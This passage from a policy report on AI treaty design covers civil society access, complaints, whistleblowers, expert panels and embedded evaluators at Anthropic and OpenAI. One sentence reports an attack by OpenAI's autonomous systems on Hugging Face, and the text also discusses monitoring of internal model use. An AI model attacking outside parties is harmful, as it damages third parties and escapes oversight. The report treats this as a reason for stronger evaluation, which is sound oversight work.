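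A committee of 19 governments examines the applications and makes recommendations to the full council of 54. If any member asks an applicant a question, the committee usually postpones its decision to a later session. A hostile government can therefore keep a group out for years without voting against it. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years while India kept sending it questions. The full council finally admitted it in December 2022. The council also overruled the committee in 2016 by accepting the Committee to Protect Journalists, by 40 votes to 5.

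A consensus rule is worse for applicants, because one country's objection is enough to keep them out and they have nobody to appeal to. In 2020 and 2021, China blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, from becoming an observer at the UN's intellectual property agency. China objected to the foundation's Taiwanese affiliate.

The ozone treaty's rule would suit an AI treaty better. If 30 parties were present, ten would have to object to keep a group out. China already operates under this rule as a party to the ozone treaty. The rule would not help in an agreement between the United States and China alone, since each would be half the membership and could exclude any group.

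The secretariat should check applications against published criteria within a fixed time, such as 60 days. Any government that objects should give its reasons in writing. Applicants should have to name their main funders, because governments and companies sometimes set up groups that look independent.

### Why governments control access

Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, argues that companies and campaign groups take part in international organisations only when states let them, and that states can change their minds. She cites Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito (2015), who estimate that 56 per cent of international organisations gave private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 per cent did two decades later. The average level of democracy among an organisation's members was the best predictor of how open it was.

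"Some form of access" can mean a seat at one open session, so these figures show that few organisations still exclude all outsiders, but not how much influence outsiders have. Daugirdas similarly notes that it is easier to show that private actors are present than to measure their impact. A plausible explanation for the link with democracy is that democratic governments are used to hearing critics, while an authoritarian government may fear that its opponents will find allies abroad.

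Many developing countries have a different objection. In the early 2000s, some complained that groups from rich countries had a stronger voice at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund than many small states did. Developing countries later led the push for rules on how the World Health Organization (WHO) deals with private bodies. By 2012, the Gates Foundation had become the WHO's second-largest contributor, after the United States, and nearly all of its money went to projects the foundation had chosen.

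This objection is reasonable and would apply to AI too. A well-funded group in London or San Francisco could send several specialists to every meeting, while a small country might send one diplomat who also covers trade and health. Limiting each group's delegation and reserving some speaking time for groups from each region would reduce the imbalance.

China's position makes access harder to negotiate. In June 2025, a new draft for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance limited stakeholders to a single plenary segment instead of the whole event, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The G77, a coalition of developing countries, and China stressed the primacy of member states and could not support even this narrower draft, though they also wanted more help for developing countries. Two months later, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution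 that involved "all relevant stakeholders", so China can evidently accept outsiders in a forum that only holds discussions.

Chinese officials may object less to companies than to campaigners. Daugirdas reports that China passed laws in 2018 to encourage its companies to join international standards bodies, and that by 2021 it held over 30 per cent of the leadership posts in the International Telecommunication Union's technical committees. Negotiators of an AI treaty might compromise by admitting companies and leaving out their critics. To prevent this, they could write both advisory councils into the same article and give them the same documents and deadlines. They could also let civil society groups attend and speak from the start, and give reluctant governments more time to accept formal complaints.

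### Closed drafting at the Council of Europe

Accredited groups need to know which meetings they can attend. In the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, observers could attend the plenary sessions, but states wrote the text elsewhere. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes the process, based partly on interviews with people involved.

The Council's governments set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2022 to write the treaty. All 46 member states could vote. The United States, Canada and Japan took part without a vote, as did 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. Any organisation that was not already a member or observer could join only if every member state consented.

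The 68 observers could speak in plenary sessions and comment on drafts, but they could not join the group that drafted the text. In January 2023, a few months before negotiations began in earnest, the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had obtained their exclusion. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group would work faster and that leaks had made governments less candid. The group's papers were confidential, so observers could not consult their organisations' members about them. States circulated some drafts, but observers had little time to respond and often repeated their written comments in plenary to make sure delegates had noticed them. Hoxtell concludes that the arrangement went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

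The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted it to cover them unless a party opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and their contractors unless a party opted in to covering other companies, and said it could not sign otherwise. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. Campaign groups argued that private companies caused most of the risks and that leaving them out would make the treaty largely symbolic.

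Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies took part, but far fewer company representatives came to plenaries after the committee released a working draft in July 2023. Companies had little need to fight, because by then they could see that the treaty would put no new duties on them directly.

The final text, completed in March 2024, largely followed the American model, but the Commission secured a requirement that each party declare, when it ratifies, how it will deal with other private activity. The positions were reversed on national security, which American officials wanted the treaty to cover so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, and the treaty exempts national security.

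Civil society had some influence on the treaty. Hoxtell credits campaign groups with securing the duty in Article 16 to assess the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also won a statement that security work exempt from the treaty must still respect international law. But they would probably have lost the argument over companies even with seats in the drafting group, since the Commission had a seat and still lost that argument.

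The concession on companies persuaded the United States to sign in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty. The other parties may therefore have weakened the treaty for the United States without gaining it as a member, although the concession may still help to bring in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

An AI treaty's negotiators will probably also want to meet in private. They could make this less of a problem by publishing a draft after each round, allowing at least 30 days for comments and listing who attended. They should also put observers' rights in the treaty. The Council of Europe's convention postpones the rules for its conference of parties until after it enters into force, so the first few states to ratify will have the most say over whether civil society can take part.

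### Speaking and being heard at the UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was much easier to enter. The United Nations asked NGOs, universities and companies for a nomination letter from the head of the organisation or department, and did not accept individuals without an affiliation. The organisers reviewed every request.

Estimates of attendance vary. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the event, put it at more than 4,000 on the first day, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript. Two days later he put it at 2,200. The United Nations' *FAQ* says over 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations other than governments. Some of these figures may count registrations.

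A government and a stakeholder jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions, and others could sign up to speak. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, gave a keynote at a multistakeholder plenary on the second day. Aneja and Gupta (2026) reported in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent in the largest share of the written submissions, and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa.

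It was harder to find out what the submissions had changed. Global Partners Digital and 31 other organisations had anticipated this problem in April, in *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked for at least half of the speaking time and for reports explaining how the organisers had dealt with contributions. The day after the Dialogue, participants at a separate meeting in Geneva were still asking how the organisers chose contributors and used their input. Several groups said they had not had a chance to engage, and some participants called the consultations "more monologue than dialogue", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026).

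Five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and other participants had little direct exchange. They asked for confirmed speaking slots, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for attendees who never got to speak to contribute.

The organisers accepted some criticisms. Earlier on the day of the separate meeting, Tammsaar had acknowledged that not every member state could be accommodated, and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had said the missing voices included indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups. On the use of submissions, the UN responds that they informed the agenda and discussions, and that anyone can read them online. López had also told reporters that the co-chairs would draw on the submissions in their summary. The co-chairs published the 18-page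 summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

Publishing submissions lets a group check that its own arrived, but not whether anyone acted on it. An 18-page summary could not answer each of 1,532 submissions, and neither could a treaty secretariat. But the secretariat could group similar proposals and publish a line or two on whether each was accepted and why. If 200 groups asked for the same change to an inspection rule, one reply would be enough.

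Stakeholders may have less influence at the second Dialogue, in May 2027. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its co-chairs will hold "intergovernmental consultations", in which only governments will agree on priorities, taking stakeholders' contributions into account. The Council of Europe's negotiators also excluded stakeholders when they began to work on a text, so campaigners should expect the same in negotiations on an AI treaty and make their main proposals early.

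### Paying for poorer groups

An open meeting is of little use to a group that cannot afford the flight or get a visa. For the first Dialogue, the UN relied on voluntary contributions to pay for selected participants from developing countries to attend. It names four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry, and two German foundations with ties to political parties, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation.

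The resolution also invites companies to contribute, as long as the contributions are public. No AI developer is on the UN's list, but under a treaty with the same rule, the companies being regulated could pay their critics' travel costs. A group that needed the money again the next year might be careful about what it said, even if the company asked for nothing in return.

The treaty's regular budget should cover a basic travel fund for civil society participants. At an assumed $4,000 a trip, bringing 50 people to two meetings a year would cost $400,000, which is small compared with the cost of an inspectorate. Donors could add to the fund but should not choose who receives the money. The treaty body should also allow remote speaking and written statements, since some people may be unable to get visas even when their travel is funded.

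### Complaints and parallel reports

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental rights, gives the public much more power than most agreements do. A person or group that believes a party is breaking the treaty can complain directly to a compliance committee, whose nine members serve as individuals. Environmental groups can nominate candidates, and the parties elect the members.

The committee first decides whether the complaint is admissible. It rejects anonymous or abusive complaints and considers whether the complainant could have gone to a national court. It can keep a complainant's name secret if she fears punishment. The government then has up to five months to reply, and the committee discusses the complaint with both sides and publishes its findings. The full meeting of the parties, held every three or four years, decides whether to endorse those findings and what to do about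 them. It can issue advice or a warning, or suspend some of a party's rights.

The public has sent the committee more than 200 complaints, while governments have made only a handful of submissions. States are reluctant to accuse one another, perhaps because they fear retaliation or need each other's help on other issues. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a party can demand a challenge inspection, and by 2025 none had done so.

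But a public complaint can take years to have any effect. In 2008, ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers, complained that almost no campaign group could challenge EU decisions in the EU's courts. The committee issued its final findings against the EU in March 2017. At a meeting that September, the EU opposed endorsing them and the parties put off the decision, the first time they had failed to endorse a finding. The EU changed its law in October 2021, almost 13 years after the complaint, and the parties then endorsed the findings.

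A government may also leave. In 2021, the parties decided to suspend some of Belarus's rights over its treatment of environmental activists, and Belarus withdrew from the convention the following year. Its departure did little harm to the convention, but an AI treaty might not survive losing China or the United States. The treaty's committee should therefore not be able to impose penalties itself.

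Such states might accept complaints more readily if an AI treaty copied the Aarhus rule that lets a new party refuse to be the subject of public complaints for up to four years. A public notice could name each state that used this delay. Meanwhile, campaigners could take their evidence to another party and ask it to raise the matter. The treaty would need much shorter deadlines than Aarhus, such as 30 days for a government's reply, because a developer could train and release several models in the time Aarhus allows. The committee should also be able to ask inspectors to look at urgent evidence before the government has replied.

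Groups can also publish parallel reports, which assess a country's compliance separately from its government's account. The 1997 landmine treaty has no inspectorate, and since 1999 campaigners have tracked its results in a yearly report called the Landmine Monitor. A treaty body only needs to circulate such a report before questioning the government concerned, and does not have to endorse it.

### What campaign groups could detect

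All these rights are useful only if civil society groups have something to report, and they can sometimes find evidence that a company's permit application leaves out. In early 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, used a hired aircraft to photograph xAI's data centre in Memphis and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. Thermal images suggested that 33 were running.

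However, power use does not show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and a small project might not stand out. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the paper's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under two weeks. The chips would draw perhaps 1.5 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Closed models cause a different problem because only their developers can examine them fully. Outside researchers can test a model once the public can use it, and campaigners can compare a company's conduct with its promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full information about its testing. PauseAI could make that accusation because both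 the commitment and the release were public. It could not have checked a model that the company used only internally.

| Possible violation | What outsiders might find | Who would probably know more |
|---|---|---|
| A large undeclared data centre | Construction, power lines, turbines and planning records | Builders, electricity companies and chip suppliers |
| A small forbidden training run | Very little | Engineers and data-centre staff |
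| Release of a model without the required tests | Missing reports, or dangerous behaviour in their own tests | The developer's safety team |
| Internal use of a forbidden model | Almost nothing | The developer's staff |

Civil society groups could find out much less in China than in the United States, where they can request public records and sue. A complaints system would therefore probably produce more cases against American companies, even if Chinese companies broke the rules just as often. The treaty body should explain this whenever it publishes the number of complaints, and inspectors should not use that number to decide which country to visit.

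### Protecting whistleblowers

For most of the violations in the table, the best source would be an insider, but insiders can lose a great deal by speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

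A treaty would help with this, because the national laws implementing it would make more of that conduct illegal. The treaty and those laws should protect contractors, cloud and chip company staff, and former employees, as well as safety researchers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, by contrast, gives special protection to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An electrician who noticed an undeclared room full of chips would have to rely on more general laws.

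Losing a job can also threaten a whistleblower's income and immigration status. A worker on an American H-1B visa who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, so a company could effectively force a foreign engineer out of the country by dismissing her. Governments should let whistleblowers stay while officials examine their claims. They could also cover legal costs and lost wages. The US Securities and Exchange Commission goes further, giving informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Rewards of that size might attract false reports, but they could also persuade an employee with shares worth millions to come forward.

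A small independent office should receive reports first and remove identifying details, rather than have them shared unfiltered as in MIRI's draft. Inspectors could still expose a source by going straight to the right room the next morning. They should first check a tip against power bills and chip sales, then investigate it during a visit that looks routine. This works only if routine visits are common enough that one more does not attract attention. The initial checks would also help catch false tips from a rival company or a foreign intelligence service.

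These protections would be weakest for people who reveal what their own government is hiding. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper details of the country's secret weapons programme. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A Chinese or American engineer who exposed a secret military AI project could also face prosecution, whatever the treaty said about retaliation. Asylum helps only people who have already left the country, preferably with their families.

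The office should publish how many reports it receives from each country, how many it checks and how long that takes, as long as the numbers are large enough to prevent individuals from being identified. If it received no reports in two years from a country with several frontier developers, fear of reporting would be a more likely explanation than perfect compliance.

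## Choosing independent experts and protecting their independence

A treaty body needs specialists when it judges a whistleblower's evidence, sets computing limits or chooses safety tests. Most people who know frontier models well work for frontier developers, did so recently, or would like to. Many others rely on developers for research money or free computing time. Appointing people who left the industry long ago would avoid the conflict of interest, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. For example, an engineer who left a developer at the end of 2022 has no inside knowledge of current models.

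Treaty designers have four main ways of dealing with experts who have company ties.

| Option | Example | How it can fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar them | EU AI Act's scientific panel | Members know too little about unreleased models | Reports rely almost entirely on published papers |
| Admit them if they disclose their ties | The ozone treaty's technology panel and the UN's AI panel | Everyone knows about the conflict, but the member still shapes the finding | Members declare interests and nobody ever steps aside |
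| Cap their number | The Oxford proposal's limit of three in each working group | Other members defer to the few insiders | Insiders draft most of the technical chapters |
| Hear them only as witnesses | Hearings in a legislature | Companies choose what to reveal | Witnesses from rival companies give the same prepared answers |

### The ozone treaty's technology panel

The Montreal Protocol has used the second option for more than three decades. Its parties must review their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies whether industries can stop using a chemical, how soon, and at what cost. It has about 20 members, most of whom lead committees on particular uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression. Well over a hundred other specialists sit on the committees.

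Governments nominate candidates, and the parties appoint the panel's members for renewable terms of up to four years. Many of the specialists work for companies that make or use the chemicals or their substitutes, so they are not strictly independent. The parties accept them because an engineer at a refrigerator manufacturer may be the only person who knows whether a substitute works in a real compressor. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that companies also benefited, because their engineers could work on a shared problem with the best people in the field.

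Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments or employers. A 1996 code of conduct requires them to disclose any business or financial interest in the chemicals, the substitutes or products that contain either, and any company funding for their participation. In 2012, the parties added more detailed guidelines on conflicts of interest. Reports must reflect minority views, so an outvoted member can put an objection on record without blocking the text.

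Travel funding is a weak point in protecting experts' independence. The treaty's trust fund pays for members from developing countries, while the others depend on their governments, their employers or their own savings. A specialist sent by a company can therefore attend every meeting more easily than a retired professor who pays her own way.

### Tightening controls without a new ratification

The panel's findings matter because the parties can act on them quickly. Under Article 2 of the protocol, they can bring forward a deadline or deepen a cut for any chemical that the treaty already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposed "adjustment" at least six months before the parties meet, and the panel can advise whether substitutes will be ready. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing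 countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, and needs no ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases, by the end of the century. A technical review in 1989 found that they could eliminate almost all of that use by 2000. In 1990 the parties changed the target to a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

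An AI treaty could put its computing limit in an annex and let the parties adjust it through a procedure like the ozone treaty's, but it would need shorter deadlines. The ozone procedure takes at least a year from proposal to legal effect. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, each new limit would already be three times too high when it took effect. Thirty days' notice and another thirty days before the change takes effect would be more realistic.

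The voting rule is harder to copy. The United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty under which other states could outvote them on the size of their own companies' models. Negotiators could require a majority of the parties that have frontier developers, as the ozone treaty requires a majority of developing countries. If only two parties had such companies, each would have a veto. That would be a serious drawback, but the two governments would still not have to ratify a change each time they agreed to tighten the limit.

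Domestic law can also obstruct adjustments. In 2006, a US federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce the ozone parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional problems. The ruling suggests that later decisions by a treaty body may not take effect automatically in the United States, although it did not concern adjustments themselves. Legislatures should authorise such changes, within stated bounds, in the law that implements the treaty.

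### The quarrel over methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a fumigant that farmers used to clear pests from soil before planting crops such as strawberries. Developed countries in the ozone treaty agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" where no alternative was technically and economically feasible. A government that wanted an exemption sent a request to the panel's methyl bromide committee, which recommended an amount for the parties to approve.

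The members who knew the subject best often had a financial stake in the committee's findings. A fumigation contractor would lose business if the committee found that farmers could manage without the chemical, while a researcher who developed alternatives might profit from the same finding. The committee's judgement was also partly economic, because a substitute that worked in a trial could still be unprofitable for a grower.

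The United States asked for an exemption to use methyl bromide in 2005, the first year of the ban, at 39 per cent of its 1991 consumption. The parties could not agree in November 2003, so they held a special meeting the following March and allowed about 35 per cent. They also ordered a review of the committee's working methods, including how long members served and what they had to declare on conflict-of-interest forms. The dispute was mainly about the size of the exemptions and how the committee had calculated them, and it would be unfair to blame it entirely on members' interests. But the parties looked closely at those interests only after a great deal of money had come to depend on the committee's numbers.

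The system recovered, and American exemptions shrank almost every year, to about 1 per cent of 1991 consumption in 2016, the last year the United States received one. An equivalent request under an AI treaty would be to exempt medical research, for example, from a computing limit. The rules on who may judge such requests should be in place before the first one arrives.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

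Members of the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. The Secretary-General proposed a single list of 40 names, balanced by region and gender, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

No more than two of the panel's members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China dominate AI computing, but their citizens together can fill at most a tenth of the seats. Many specialists work outside their own countries, which makes the limit less of a handicap. The limit also makes the panel more credible to governments of countries that have no frontier developers.

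Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but a job at an AI company does not disqualify them. The panel includes Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Their membership is defensible because the panel only summarises evidence and cannot make binding recommendations. It would be much harder to defend if the panel decided which of Google's or Alibaba's models could go on sale.

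The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) welcomed it as a contrast to the G7 lunch with technology executives in June. She had reasons to be encouraging, since she heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, and was about to co-lead a session of the UN Global Dialogue. She was more critical in September, when she and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora complained in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that scientists and diplomats were on separate tracks "with no structured way to talk to one another". They asked for a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before its next session in May.

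Since its early years, the ozone treaty has let its parties ask its technology panel a question and then vote on a control that depends on the answer. There are no controls for the UN panel to inform. The United States voted against the panel's membership even though two of the experts were American, which shows how a single vote on a whole list can make it easy for a powerful state to reject the experts. Under a treaty, governments should be able to object to individual candidates and give reasons.

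### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for a scientific panel, and they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert publishes a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone.

Strict rules make sense here because the panel can prompt an investigation. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand documents from the company and evaluate the model, and it may appoint panel members to help. This partly makes up for the lack of insiders, since experts don't need to have worked at a company if the law can make the company answer their questions. They still need to know what to ask, though. The UN panel could not compel companies to answer,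 so it has more need of members who already know the answers.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, some companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders had often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught problems that arose earlier, such as an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because a model can do harm inside the company long before any customer uses it.

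On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Сизов, 2026). METR publishes its results. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

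An earlier assessment shows how much the redaction terms matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team started on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose this and publish its main conclusions about risk. The redactions may have been justified, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

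METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's choice of an evaluator with the right to publish such a disagreement suggests that it wanted more than praise.

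OpenAI signed up four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) on 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI). The terms vary by assessor and are stricter than Anthropic's terms for METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant more access and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

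Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the team's publication terms. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

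| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Selected models, records and staff for four months |
| Who publishes | METR | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | Apollo Research, in two reports |
| What the company can redact | Preset categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
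| How the evaluator can respond | Say whether a redaction was justified | Report refusals and their effect on its conclusions | Explain how redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this work had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought the scheme fell short of Altman's promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

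That also means nobody can force OpenAI to continue. Transluce hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. Gyges (2026) made a similar objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing before Anthropic published its terms that the company could revoke any authority METR had. The October terms protect what METR publishes, but METR's presence in the building still depends on Anthropic keeping its promise. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but banks have no power to remove those examiners.

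### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators can have a reason to please the companies even when the companies don't pay them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR took none from Anthropic. But Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The donors may well want tough evaluations, but their money comes from the industry, and Transluce would have to replace more than a third of its income if they stopped giving.

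In September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that developers not own or govern evaluation organisations, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The forum's longer standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it. For example, the checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they did so recently or are negotiating for a job.

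One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company's research, and METR could still answer "No" to that question. METR disclosed the talks, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source, but the evaluator still worked on the project. Medical and scientific bodies have stricter rules. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. American heart associations let a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

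Assessors' ties to competitors are a problem in AI too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. Neither company's announcements show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the forum's twelve member organisations also share funders and staff. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, and a rule excluding everyone with a former colleague at a developer would leave hardly anyone to do the work. But a treaty body should not count agreement between two groups that share funders or staff as two independent opinions.

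### What a treaty would have to change

A treaty body could not rely on these arrangements as they stand. National law would have to guarantee evaluators access, as it does for bank examiners, so that a company could not end an awkward evaluation by declining to renew it. The treaty body should choose the evaluators and assign them to companies, preferably rotating them between companies about every two years. A company could object to an individual on security or conflict-of-interest grounds, but the secretariat would decide. Foreign governments would also want some say in the selection, since an all-American team at an American company would do little to reassure China.

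The company should be able to propose redactions from the public report, and the secretariat should rule on them within a fixed time. The treaty's technical body would see the full version, including results on models that the company uses only internally. A ban on publishing those results may be tolerable in a six-week pilot, but under a treaty the technical body would need to know about a dangerous model before its release. Evaluators should also be able to speak to any employee in private and use what they learn without the company's confirmation. Otherwise, the company could block an engineer's warning by declining to confirm it.

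Evaluators will need more than legal access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that they have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly stressed expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the first few years, evaluators' reports will contain a lot of judgement, so it will be more important to know who the evaluators are. The treaty body could publish a short list of claims that every developer must support with evidence, such as that its monitoring covers all internal use of a model.

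### A procedure for appointing the panel

An AI treaty's expert panel might have 20 voting members. Governments, universities and professional bodies could nominate candidates, and individuals could also apply directly. A selection committee of scientists and auditors would check candidates' qualifications and interests and publish a shortlist with reasons. The parties would then vote on each candidate separately, and a third of them could reject a candidate. No more than four members should share a nationality. The UN's limit of two in 40 suits a panel that summarises research, but a panel that sets test methods needs more people from the countries where developers work.

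**Eligibility and cooling-off.** Voting members should have had no job, consulting contract or shares with an AI developer, or with one of its main suppliers or investors, in the previous two years. They should also disclose such ties from the previous four years, including those of a spouse or dependent child. A four-year ban would protect independence better, but it would exclude almost everyone who has worked on recent models. Current company engineers could give evidence and join working groups, up to three per group, but they should leave before the panel votes.

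Members who enter job talks with a developer should report them within a week and stop working on matters that affect that developer. An unsolicited offer that a member turns down at once should not count as job talks, because otherwise a company could disqualify a critic by offering her a job. After leaving the panel, members should wait a year before working for a company whose models they judged, and they should be paid if the restriction keeps them out of work.

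**Funding.** The treaty's regular budget should pay panel members a salary as well as their travel costs. If 20 members each earned $250,000 a year for half-time work, their salaries would total $5 million a year. If governments want developers to bear the cost, they can charge every developer a fee under a fixed formula and pay it into the regular budget, so that no company can reduce the panel's income by withholding its share. Members should not accept free computing from a developer except to test that developer's models.

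The panel should publish its findings without approval from governments or companies. Two thirds of the members with no conflict of interest on the question would have to agree, and any who disagreed could publish a dissent. If three of the panel's 20 members stepped aside because of conflicts, 12 of the remaining 17 would have to agree. Secret evidence could go in an annex for the executive council, but the public version should state how much the conclusions depend on it.

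Powerful states and companies sometimes try to remove officials they dislike. In 2001, an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced as chairman of the UN's climate science panel. The next year, Watson lost his bid for a second term to a candidate the United States supported. Also in 2002, the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation, and member states voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the post.

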